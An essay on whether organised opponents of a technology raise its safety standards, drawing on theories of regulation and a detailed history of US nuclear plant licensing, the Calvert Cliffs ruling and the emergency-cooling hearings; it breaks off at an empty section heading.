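# Do organised opponents of a technology raise its safety standards?

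## The question and how to test it

Until about 1925 American trucks worked almost entirely inside cities, and freight between cities went mostly by rail. Better engines and roads changed that, and by 1930 trucks carried about 4 percent of intercity freight. The railways saw the threat early and fought it partly through state law. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which seems reasonable because heavy trucks wear out roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station and 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the train, even though the same load does the same damage to the road either way. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites this as a case where the railways' influence on the rule was beyond dispute.

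Organised opponents of a technology are groups that campaign to stop, slow or restrict it, as the railways did with trucking. Unions, threatened industries and activist bodies have campaigned against nuclear power, gene technology, vaccines, ride-hailing and driverless vehicles, and now against AI. They usually argue from safety. The question is whether they improved safety and, if so, whether they did it through lawsuits, technical hearings, laws that keep a human operator on board, campaigns for equal rules, public alarm or delay.

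The motives of a technology's opponents don't settle the question. A railway that wants to cripple trucking might still be right that heavy trucks wreck roads, and an activist with nothing to gain might win a rule that gets people killed. So it helps to separate safety standards from safety outcomes. A safety standard is a binding requirement meant to lower the harm a technology does. A safety outcome is the harm that then occurs, in deaths, injuries or accidents, including harm from whatever people use instead.

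### Who opposes, and what a rule is worth to them

The most valuable rule for a union is usually one that requires a person. A law that requires a trained driver in driverless trucks protects jobs whether or not it prevents crashes. Stigler mentions building unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. But union members often breathe the dust or ride the train themselves, and they know where the equipment fails. So a union can have two honest reasons to want the same rule, jobs and safety, and an outsider will struggle to tell which one explains its support.

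An incumbent industry gains when a rival's costs rise or its product leaves the market. In Stigler's example, butter producers want margarine suppressed. Taxi owners who ask that ride-hailing firms obey taxi rules are in a similar position, since they already pay to comply with them. Incumbents may care about the rival's customers, but they would profit from the rule even if they didn't.

Most activist groups have no financial stake in the rule. They gain the result they believe in, and perhaps members and standing. This makes their motives more credible, but they could still be wrong about the risk.

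A second division cuts across all of these groups. Some people who oppose a technology want it made safe, and some want it gone. One coalition often includes both, and they can make the same demand for years because stricter rules suit either purpose. They disagree once someone meets the demand. A critic who wanted a safer reactor has a reason to stop once the reactor is safer. Someone who wants no reactors likes the rule largely because it is expensive, and would not welcome a cheap way to comply. It is therefore useful to ask what the members of any campaign would accept. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), by Bruce Yandle, gives a similar example from the alcohol trade. Illegal sellers of liquor like a law that closes the bars on Sunday, but would not back a law against drinking on Sunday, because they "want to limit competition, not intake."

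### What a campaign can change

A campaign can succeed in several ways. It can bring about a stricter written rule, which is the most visible result, or better enforcement of existing rules, which gets less attention and may matter more. It can reduce the number of people harmed, which is the result everyone claims to want. It can also create a barrier with no safety content, such as the two-station weight limit in Texas.

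A single law can both tighten standards and create a barrier. Yandle's favourite example is the 1977 American clean air law, which required costly scrubbers (devices that clean a plant's exhaust) on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did interests tied to the dirty, high-sulphur coal of the eastern states, since buyers of cleaner western coal now had to pay for scrubbers anyway. On paper, the law tightened standards a great deal. It also created a barrier to new plants, because standards of this type usually bind new plants more tightly than old ones, which gives the owners of old plants an advantage. Neither fact establishes how much cleaner the air became.

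A rule can create a barrier to entry and still work. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work, makes this point in an essay summarised in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms bear that cost far more easily than small ones, but the requirement may still do patients more good than harm.

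### Counting total harm

Whether fewer people get hurt depends on more than the new technology. Write Q for total use (all the miles people travel, say), q for the part of it that goes to the new technology, and r for the harm per unit of use. Total harm is then

H = q·r_new + (Q − q)·r_old

In an invented example, people use 100 units in all, 60 with the new technology at a risk of 4 per unit and 40 with the old one at a risk of 10. Harm is 60×4 + 40×10 = 640. Opponents then win a strict rule that cuts the new technology's risk from 4 to 3. The rule also makes the technology more expensive or scarcer, so its use falls from 60 units to 20 and the old technology supplies the other 80. Harm rises to 20×3 + 80×10 = 860.

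The new technology became a quarter safer, but total harm rose by about a third. Anyone who counted only the new technology's victims would see a fall from 240 to 60 and judge the rule a success.

The same formula, rearranged, gives the break-even point:

H = Q·r_old − q·(r_old − r_new)

Each unit of use that moves to the new technology reduces total risk by the difference between the two technologies' risks. Before the rule, the difference was 6 and 60 units had moved, for a total reduction of 360. After the rule, the difference is 7, so at least 360/7, or about 51 units, must move to achieve the same reduction. The rule drove away 40 of the 60 units, when losing more than eight or nine was enough to make the total reduction smaller than before.

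With different numbers, strict rules could easily reduce harm. If the new technology's risk were 12 instead of 4, each unit that went back to the old way would reduce harm by 2, and the people who wanted the technology gone would be right about harm. A rule might also reassure buyers. If risk fell to 3 and use rose to 70, harm would be 510. In the formula, a critic who wants the technology made safe is trying to lower r_new, and an opponent who wants it gone is trying to lower q. Which of them does more good depends mostly on r_old, which campaigns on either side seldom emphasise.

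One complication is that total use Q can shrink if a rule makes everything more expensive. Another is that r_new is hardest to know early on, when opponents tend to be loudest. When people fear a rare and very large accident, a few years without one are little evidence about the risk.

Regulators have their own reasons to neglect the second half of the formula. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts far too much weight on errors of commission, such as approving a drug that hurts people, compared with errors of omission, such as holding back a drug that would have helped. The agency does this partly to avoid blame. A campaign against a new technology probably pushes regulators in the same direction, since it draws attention to the new technology's victims but not to the old one's.

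### Four theories of what opponents do

Stigler gives the most pessimistic answer, that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry wants four things from the state: money, control over who may enter the market, power over substitutes and complements, and fixed prices. Opposition to a new technology falls under the third. On this view, a safety rule won by an incumbent is a barrier to the new technology, and any gain in safety is incidental.

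Stigler tested the idea on truck weights across 48 states. If railways shaped the limits, then limits should be tighter where trucks threatened railways most, which was on short hauls. The limits followed this pattern. For four-wheel trucks, the legal weight rose by about 2,900 pounds for every extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where more of the highways had a good surface. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. But strong roads can bear heavy trucks, so a state that cared only about its roads would also have set looser limits where the surfaces were good. Stigler grants that cause and effect could run either way between road quality and weight limits. For six-wheel trucks the fit was much weaker, and the road factor was no longer significant. So even in Stigler's own example,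 the public's interest seems to have influenced the limits alongside the railways' interest. A critique that ProMarket ran on the fiftieth anniversary of his paper, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The whole idea is now known as "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the paper that he never used the phrase in it.

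Yandle's theory also includes activists. He developed it as a government economist, after he had expected industry to welcome his attacks on costly rules but found that firms feared he might succeed. His original *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described the coalition behind Sunday closing laws: Baptists who wanted the bars shut on principle, and bootleggers who wanted the bars' customers. He later argued that lasting regulation needs both groups, because the Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat and the bootleggers supply money. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, which can include barriers to competitors, while Baptists monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. Yandle's theory therefore allows for a rule that is poorly designed for safety but still enforced.

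Baptists and bootleggers need not be opponents of a technology. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle suggests that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency, may be both. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI, describes safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers.

How a rule that costs everyone money can still enrich someone is the subject of Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They consider a dominant firm with many small competitors. Anything that raises the competitors' costs makes them produce less, and the price goes up. The dominant firm comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. In symbols, the strategy pays when

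ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)·ε_s))

where ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC the rise in its rivals' marginal cost, σ its market share, ε the elasticity of demand (how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises) and ε_s the elasticity of the rivals' supply. Suppose the firm holds 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2.5. The bottom line comes to 2. A rule that adds $4 to the rivals' cost per unit then lifts the price by $2, and the dominant firm profits as long as the rule costs it less than $2. If it already complies, the rule costs it nothing and it keeps the whole $2. Salop and Scheffman name a mandatory product standard as something that can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. Their model has all firms selling the same thing, so it fits taxis against ride-hailing better than it fits trains against trucks.

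The fourth theory is the most favourable to opponents. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked how lawmakers keep control of agencies they seldom inspect. One method is the "police patrol", in which Congress looks for violations by examining a sample of what agencies do. The other is the "fire alarm", in which Congress writes procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the law and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still teaches the distinction in its oversight manual, and notes that outsiders can watch more activities, in more depth, than Congress could alone. The right to intervene in a nuclear licensing case is a fire alarm of this sort. If the theory is right, opponents raise safety, whatever their motives, when they find a real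 fault and someone with power acts on it.

Organised opponents need lawmakers to believe them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise an alarm are by definition affected by the decision, and usually hold more extreme views than the lawmakers they are alerting. Drawing on earlier work by Lupia and McCubbins, she says such a report is credible when the group gives something up to make it, would suffer for lying, or wants what the lawmaker wants. A union that has dealt with a regulator for decades has much more reputation to lose than a campaign formed last month. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that when overseers rely on crude signals about a complicated matter, the regulation of risk becomes biased and inconsistent. Alarms raised only about the new technology would be a crude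 signal of this kind.

All four theories can be true of the same campaign. A union may warn of a real danger, side with an incumbent that profits, and end up with a rule that protects workers and blocks a rival.

### Who gets the credit

Stigler advised inferring a rule's purpose from its effects, on the assumption that whoever gained from the rule had wanted it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows why that fails. It models a drug regulator that learns about a product's dangers over time and must decide when to stop reviewing and approve. Larger and older firms do better in the model even though producers have no political influence. The regulator is less uncertain about firms that apply often, so it decides on their products sooner. Early entrants get quicker approval because organised patients are pressing for a first treatment. Delay also hurts a large firm less relative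 to its assets. Because a rule can favour incumbents even when none of them asked for it, their gains alone don't prove that they influenced it.

The same trouble arises when opponents claim credit for safety, because accidents, insiders and regulators raise standards too. The American drug law of 1938, for example, can be explained in three ways. The first credits campaigners. According to the FDA's own history page, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a new generation of muckraking journalists and consumer groups helped the cause. The second credits the regulator, since the same page describes the FDA itself as petitioning for a stronger law. The third credits a disaster. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts how 71 adults and 34 children died in the autumn of 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that could be sold without government approval. The law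 followed within a year. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes this third kind of explanation, in which a dramatic event stirs the public and the outcry moves politicians to act, as a rival to capture theory.

The Senate had held hearings on a new drug law as early as December 1933. Four years of pressure had not produced a statute, which suggests that the deaths mattered a great deal. But by then there was already a bill, and there were people who knew what they wanted in it. Congress might have passed a weaker law, or the same law later, without the campaign, and it might have passed nothing for years without the deaths. I know of no way to divide the credit exactly, but for each case we need to ask what would have happened without the opponents if everything else had stayed the same.

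Some evidence comes closer than the rest to showing what regulators would have done without organised opponents. If a final rule follows wording in an opponent's filing that the regulator's earlier draft lacked, the opponent probably made the difference. If neighbouring states or countries saw the same accidents but had weaker opposition, their rules show roughly what regulators do unprompted. This comparison can mislead, because opponents gather where a technology looks most dangerous, and a dangerous plant would draw stricter rules with or without them. Where opponents stopped a technology outright, there is no standard to compare, only the record of whatever people used instead.

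## Lawsuits and hearings against nuclear plants

American nuclear power is a good place to look for evidence because federal law gave opponents a formal part in licensing each plant, and the boards that heard them published their decisions. Those decisions often show what opponents asked for and what they got.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which heard objections to nuclear plants, responsible for both promoting the industry and protecting the public. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the regulator's own historians, Walker and Wellock (2010), write that these duties proved incompatible, and that the AEC gradually lost credibility on safety because it put weapons and promotion first. A 1974 law moved its regulatory work to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

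### How the public got in

A utility needed one approval to build a plant and another to run it. To get a construction permit, it submitted a safety analysis to the AEC. The agency's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, each reviewed the analysis. A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing and decided whether there was reasonable assurance that the plant would not put people at undue risk. When the plant was nearly finished, the utility applied for an operating licence and the reviews began again, although after 1962 this stage needed a hearing only if someone contested the licence. The losing side could appeal within the agency and then to the federal courts.

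The AEC issued construction permits before designs were complete. Reactors were changing quickly, and it expected to settle open questions during construction. Unions were among the first to object. In the 1950s the AEC let a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison start building a fast breeder reactor (a type that makes new fuel as it runs) on Lake Erie, despite its advisory committee's reservations. An electrical workers' union fought the permit up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1961.

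Members of the public and groups with an interest that a plant might affect could apply to join the case as parties, called intervenors. Intervenors could call witnesses and cross-examine those of the utility and the staff. Joining was fairly easy, but taking part properly was expensive. Linda Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), the fullest study of these cases, cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars to fight one construction permit. In 1974 the Carolina Environmental Study Group, which had no lawyer, agreed to submit all its evidence at once in writing, and then asked the board to accept some technical articles as established fact. The rules did not allow this, so the group's research on radiation never entered the record.

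Limits on what intervenors could argue mattered even more than money. An intervenor could claim that a plant broke a regulation but not, except in very unusual circumstances, that the regulation was too weak. Questions about all plants belonged in rulemaking, where an agency writes a general rule instead of deciding one licence. This made sense, because otherwise every board would have had to re-examine the same physics, but the most serious doubts about reactors applied to all of them. For example, in the case described in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. AEC* (1974, text on Justia), intervenors raised 31 contentions about safety and radiation. The board rejected 17 as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, the intervenors waived three, and one went to a hearing. The board set aside the remaining ten because it considered them attacks on the AEC's general rules, including those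 on emergency cooling.

### Calvert Cliffs

The opponents won their best-known court victory under the National Environmental Policy Act, which from 1 January 1970 required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC had always maintained that it could regulate only radiation, and the courts had agreed. It had therefore refused to regulate the warm water that plants released into rivers and bays, which can harm fish. The AEC took eleven months to write rules under the new law, and it read the law narrowly. Environmentalists fighting a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to the federal appeals court in Washington.

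The court ruled on 23 July 1971. In the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the judges ordered the AEC to rewrite four of its rules:

- Licensing boards could ignore environmental questions unless someone raised them. The court wanted boards to consider them in every case, and thought it unrealistic to expect that an intervenor with enough money and information would always turn up.
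- Nobody could raise non-radiological issues at a hearing announced before 4 March 1971, which was 14 months after the law took effect.
- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for water quality for example, the AEC asked no further questions. The court pointed out that a plant can meet a standard and still do damage, and somebody has to weigh this damage against the plant's benefits.
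- For plants that already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changes until the operating licence, when changes would be most expensive. The court told it to think seriously about pausing construction and ordering backfits, which are new requirements for plants already licensed or built.

The Calvert Cliffs case was about environmental review, not reactor safety, and the court enforced a procedure for that review. The judges did not find that the plant was dangerous or that it should not go ahead. They said courts probably could not overturn the AEC's final balance of costs and benefits unless that balance was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight.

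The AEC did not appeal. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry meeting in October not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles." After the ruling, the magazine Resources counted 97 reactors, with 65 applications pending, that now needed environmental review. About a third of them were under construction. Ten more were running at reduced power and needed review before going to full power. The AEC was poorly prepared for this work because its licensing and inspection caseload had grown by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff had grown by about 50 percent. In 1972 Congress, worried about power shortages, let the AEC issue temporary operating licences without the review for about a year.

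The group that sued over Calvert Cliffs changed the rules for about a hundred reactors but did not stop construction at the plant itself. In November 1971 the AEC decided that continuing would do little further harm to the environment, while stopping would be very expensive.

The environment did benefit. By 1971 the plans for most new plants on inland waterways included cooling towers or ponds, and the AEC later ordered towers at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina in response to the Environmental Protection Agency. But Walker and Wellock attribute the general change to the utilities, which resisted cooling equipment at first and then found that lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost more than the towers. The change was well under way when the court ruled, so the threat of opposition probably contributed as much as the ruling.

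Environmental reviews could even have made reactors less safe if they had taken engineers away from checking reactors. The AEC had feared this. Cohen's figures, given later in this section, are somewhat reassuring because the cases that ran longest were those in which accidents were an issue.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

The main fight over reactor safety was about what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. The core keeps producing heat after shutdown because fission products are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency cooling system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel may melt. For years the AEC did not worry much about this, because it expected the strong containment building around each reactor to hold in whatever escaped. But reactors grew quickly, from the 515-megawatt plant that a New Jersey utility ordered in 1963, the largest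 of its day, to a typical new plant of 800 to 1,100 megawatts by the end of the decade. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion.

The AEC's advisory committee raised the concern in 1966, and a task force concluded the next year that a melted core could break through containment. Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, and there was very little evidence that it would work. The AEC had planned a test reactor to find out, but it kept diverting the project's money to the breeder reactor it favoured.

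In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a small model reactor. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam in the vessel pushed the coolant back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model differed from a real plant in many other ways. The tests showed that the calculations engineers relied on had missed something important, though not that real systems would fail. The flaw in the calculations was arguably the more serious problem, because nobody was going to check them by breaking a pipe in a full-size plant.

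The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, before its task force had finished, it published "interim acceptance criteria" that every emergency cooling system had to meet. In practice these limited the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to lower their power.

The news got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless." Its members also took part in individual licensing cases. In a hearing transcript kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the intervenors' lawyer, Anthony Roisman, tells the board that he has brought Daniel Ford, who co-wrote the Union's critique, to help with cross-examination. Roisman had also argued the Calvert Cliffs case. A small number of lawyers and scientists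 could therefore make the same argument at one plant after another.

The AEC wanted to prevent this, so on 30 November 1971 it announced a rulemaking on emergency cooling to deal with the question once for all plants. The restriction on general questions partly helped the opponents here. They kept raising the issue in cases where it did not belong, so the AEC had to provide a separate proceeding for it.

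According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the participants when the hearing opened in January 1972 were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, an alliance of sixty citizens' groups with the Union as its technical arm. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The AEC let participants cross-examine one another's witnesses, which is unusual in rulemaking, so the Union's scientists could help question, on the record, the people who had done the calculations.

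Some of the most damaging evidence came from the government's side, as the hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts were divided over the interim criteria. Scientists at its national laboratories shared some of the Union's reservations, though not its alarm. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit alleged that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee and the heads of its own cooling research programme. The committee preferred to stay out of the hearings. In a letter to Schlesinger, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it insisted that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports, which would keep individual members' doubts out of the record.

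This resembles the "fire alarm" of McCubbins and Schwartz, except that the AEC's own advisers, not the intervenors, had identified the danger, and its researchers had run the tests. The intervenors drew public attention and asked questions that insiders had to answer in public.

The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973, with what Walker and Wellock call "small but important revisions" to the interim criteria. The clearest change was to the limits on fuel cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel. Hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and can then shatter when cold water hits it. The interim criteria had allowed the cladding to reach 2,300°F (1,260°C) in a calculated accident. The final rule lowered the limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and added that no more than 17 percent of the tube's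 thickness could oxidise. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* explains that both limits were meant to keep the core in a shape that water can still cool.

The two limits held up well. Chung and Garde (1979) tested oxidised tubes at Argonne National Laboratory and judged that the limits erred on the side of safety. When new alloys raised the question again, *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) used the 1973 hearing record to trace the origin of the limits. At a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting in 2007, a speaker said that regulators had relied on them for more than 30 years.

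The AEC already had interim criteria in June 1971, before the hearings, so the opponents deserve credit for at most the difference between those and the final criteria. Some of that credit belongs to the laboratory scientists. But without outside pressure the AEC would probably have kept the interim criteria, since it had tried to settle the matter quickly and privately. The hearings also encouraged the backfitting of older plants. Cohen describes emergency cooling as a major investment for these plants, and Consolidated Edison closed its Indian Point 1 reactor instead of paying for it.

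Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth petitioned the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, but the AEC refused. The dispute went on to the D.C. Circuit in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Robinson 1975).

The effect on safety is harder to judge than the effect on the standard. No American power reactor has had the large pipe break that the rule was designed for, so there are no accidents to compare. The argument that the rule prevented harm relies on the laboratory tests and an estimate of how likely such a break was.

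### The limit the Supreme Court set

The AEC had allowed cross-examination in the cooling hearings by choice. Opponents wanted it as a right, and some judges were sympathetic. In *Friends of the Earth v. AEC*, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), a judge said that ideally opposing experts would clash and have some right to cross-examine.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, opposed the operating licence for the Vermont Yankee plant, partly because the licensing board had refused to consider the effects of reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of the waste. The AEC then opened a rulemaking on these effects. It held a two-day hearing in February 1973, without cross-examination, and wrote a rule that assigned them numerical values. The D.C. Circuit overturned the rule in 1976 because it found the procedure inadequate.

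On 3 April 1978 the Supreme Court reversed this decision by seven votes to none. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice Rehnquist (1978) wrote that the general law on agency procedure sets, with rare exceptions, the most that courts can demand in a rulemaking, though agencies may offer more. He argued that if judges could add procedures whenever they thought a hearing inadequate, agencies would not know what was enough and would protect themselves by holding a full trial-style hearing on every rule. The Court sent the question of whether the AEC had enough evidence for its rule back to the lower court.

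At the same time, the Court decided a second case, about two reactors at Midland, Michigan. A coalition that included environmental groups and the United Automobile Workers had submitted 119 environmental contentions, 17 of them about energy conservation, but stayed away from the later hearings. Rehnquist criticised this, writing that intervenors had to take part in a way that made clear what they wanted the agency to consider, and that hearings should not become a game. He added that Congress had decided to try nuclear energy and that the courts were not the place to reopen that decision.

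The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) noted that lawyers disagreed widely about how much the ruling would change. The ruling did not undo Calvert Cliffs, which concerned a procedure that Congress had written into a statute. But opponents could now get another hearing like the one on emergency cooling only if the agency agreed.

Before the Supreme Court reversed it, the 1976 ruling led the NRC to stop issuing licences for three months while it revised its environmental reviews. The suspension affected the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville plants, which no private intervenor had opposed. Congress's auditors later attributed about three months of Hartsville's delay to the court decision and several other delays to slow work at the NRC, which took 33 days to get a short, routine notice printed. Opponents can therefore delay plants they have not challenged.

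### What intervenors won case by case

Lawsuits and national hearings were rare. Most opponents spent their time in licensing hearings for a single plant. Cohen read the published decisions on 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974, excluding duplicate units at the same site. Of the 92 cases that licensing boards resolved before 1977, 18 percent were uncontested and 33 percent involved a well-funded intervenor. The rest mostly involved neighbours or state governments with modest resources.

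Cohen sorted the objections into six types and recorded how each one ended. She then estimated how long each type added to licensing, using a regression of the form

T = a + b·(year of application) + c·(types of objection raised) + e

where T is the number of months from application to permit, a is the time for a 1966 application with no objections (15.1 months), b and c are the months that each year and each type of objection added, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. She also tried the manufacturer, the architect-engineer and the type of plant, found that none of them had a consistent effect, and dropped them. The model accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in licensing time.

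| Type of objection | Times raised | Resolved against intervenors | Effect on licensing time, in months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | +6.4 (3.4) |
| Environmental damage from the plant | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | +0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents, including emergency cooling | 18 | 18 | +11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality control, evacuation, security | 14 | 14 | +7.1 (3.2) |
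| Fairness and procedure | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Intervenors lost most of the time. They raised 56 objections across the three safety categories, and 52 failed. The other four led to extra monitoring or tests. Boards rejected all 18 objections about accidents and all 14 about quality control, evacuation and security because they were general questions that did not belong in the case. Intervenors won outright on substance only four times, all on environmental objections. One of these persuaded the AEC to consider energy conservation at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, but the board still approved the plant.

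Yet objections about accidents, which never succeeded, were associated with the longest delays. For a 1970 application, the model predicts 28.8 months (15.1 + 13.7) without any objections and 40 months if someone raised accidents. Objections to procedure, the kind the industry complained about most, added no delay. Almost every case with a well-funded intervenor included procedural objections, so they should have lengthened the delays if opponents had been holding up plants through legal manoeuvres.

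Cohen attributes the delay to the regulators' own uncertainty. Licensing boards could have thrown out general questions about accidents at the start, but they often let intervenors argue them and discussed them at length before ruling them out of order. She takes this as a sign that boards and staff were worried too. If she is right, speeding up the process would have cut time spent on real doubts.

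Another possible reading is that opponents raised accidents most often at plants where accidents were a serious problem, such as those near towns, which would have taken longer anyway. The regression has no measure of how difficult a site was, so it can't separate the effect of the site from the effect of raising accidents. The sample is also small, and Cohen warns that the size of the estimates may not apply to other cases. Individual cases also varied. Two contested 1970 applications in which safety was the main issue took 40 and 41 months, but a third took only 29, about as long as most of that year's uncontested ones. The uncontested Forked River plant in New Jersey took 37 months, mainly because the AEC needed 26 months to assemble a licensing board.

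Cohen concludes that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the plant they were fighting. The AEC and NRC demanded design changes in every application they reviewed up to 1978, including the uncontested ones. She concludes that intervenors had more effect on general rules. Calvert Cliffs began as an intervention in one plant's case, and the many objections about emergency cooling contributed to rules that applied to every commercial reactor.

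The other big rulemaking of the early 1970s covered radiation from normal operation, and it shows that a stricter standard may not reduce harm. The AEC allowed plants to expose a person standing at the fence all year to a radiation dose of up to 0.5 rem. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, claimed that 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year if everyone received the permitted dose. Most specialists thought the real risk from plants was far smaller, but the AEC wanted to reassure people. In June 1971 it proposed design objectives that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Yet in 1968 most plants had released less than 3 percent of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. The new guidelines mostly matched what plants were already doing, so they can't have spared many people harm, although they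 did make it harder for a careless plant to do worse.

### Scrutiny that never shows up as a win

Counting intervenors' wins may understate their contribution. In the 1974 case over the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the chairman of the Appeal Board (the body that reviewed licensing boards' decisions) defended public participation, saying that many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined "were raised in the first instance by an intervenor." His word carries some weight because he worked for the agency and had no obvious reason to flatter its critics. But the issues intervenors raised did not necessarily lead to changes in a plant.

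In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings* (1982), a guide for intervenors, Hansell, a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, explains that intervenors could matter even when they lost, because staff members work more thoroughly when they expect to be cross-examined about their work. Hansell gives two examples. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, persistent intervenors showed that the plans had only one room for spreading the electrical cables, although the utility had maintained that there were two, one of them a backup. At the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a permit that would have let the plant release radioactive material into a river three miles upstream of the water intake for a large Tulsa suburb.

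This is plausible, and Cohen also thinks that the staff prepared better cases when intervenors were present. But Hansell was writing for people who wanted to intervene, and the claim isn't based on any measurement. He acknowledged that the NRC had never refused a power plant a licence, and that courts would usually reverse it only over its reading of the law and almost never over its technical judgement. He advised groups that only wanted to stop a plant to be cautious about litigation.

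Local opposition may have made the biggest difference to where plants were built. After one contested review, the AEC decided that Newbold Island in New Jersey was too close to a populated area, and the utility moved its reactors to Hope Creek. In 1963 and 1964, residents protested against a proposed plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault, and Walker and Wellock credit the protests with a vital role in ending the project. Ending it protected residents from that reactor without anyone having to win a hearing about earthquakes or set a new earthquake standard. Whether they were safer overall depends on what generated their electricity instead.

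Opponents did not always favour more protection. At Vermont Yankee, the AEC's staff and advisory committee wanted to fill the containment with nitrogen so that hydrogen building up during an accident could not explode. Both the utility and the intervenors opposed this.

### What accidents changed

Cohen reports that by 1978 the NRC and its predecessor had ordered only two major backfits across the industry. They ordered changes to emergency cooling after a campaign by outside critics and insiders, and to fire protection after an accident.

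The fire at Browns Ferry broke out in March 1975, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set light to the insulation around some electrical cables. It damaged the controls for safety equipment and shut the plant for months. The NRC then ordered new fire systems at other plants, at a cost of about $1 million each, which was cheap by nuclear standards. The need for them was hard to dispute, because a fire in one place had disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC would very likely have acted even without intervenors.

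On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then set new requirements for operator training, control-room instruments and emergency planning at plants across the country. Opponents had been asking for tougher regulation for a decade, but the accident led to more changes than all their licensing cases.

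That comparison is a little unfair to the opponents, because an accident leads to a rule only after harm or a near miss. The emergency-cooling rule came roughly three years after a failed laboratory test, and nobody had to get hurt first. Years of argument about reactor safety may also have made the NRC readier to act in 1979, though this would be hard to test.

But accidents also reveal problems that neither side has raised. The cooling hearings had concentrated on a large pipe suddenly breaking. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, and the emergency cooling came on automatically, as designed. But the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned the cooling down.

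## Delay, cost and what is used instead

The requirements that followed Three Mile Island probably made American reactors safer, but meeting them took time and money. A utility that gave up on a reactor usually still had customers who wanted electricity, and if it burned coal instead, people downwind breathed the smoke. Opponents can therefore lower the risk of each unit of nuclear electricity and still raise total harm. Whether they did depends on how many reactors they stopped and what replaced the lost electricity.

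### Why reactors became expensive

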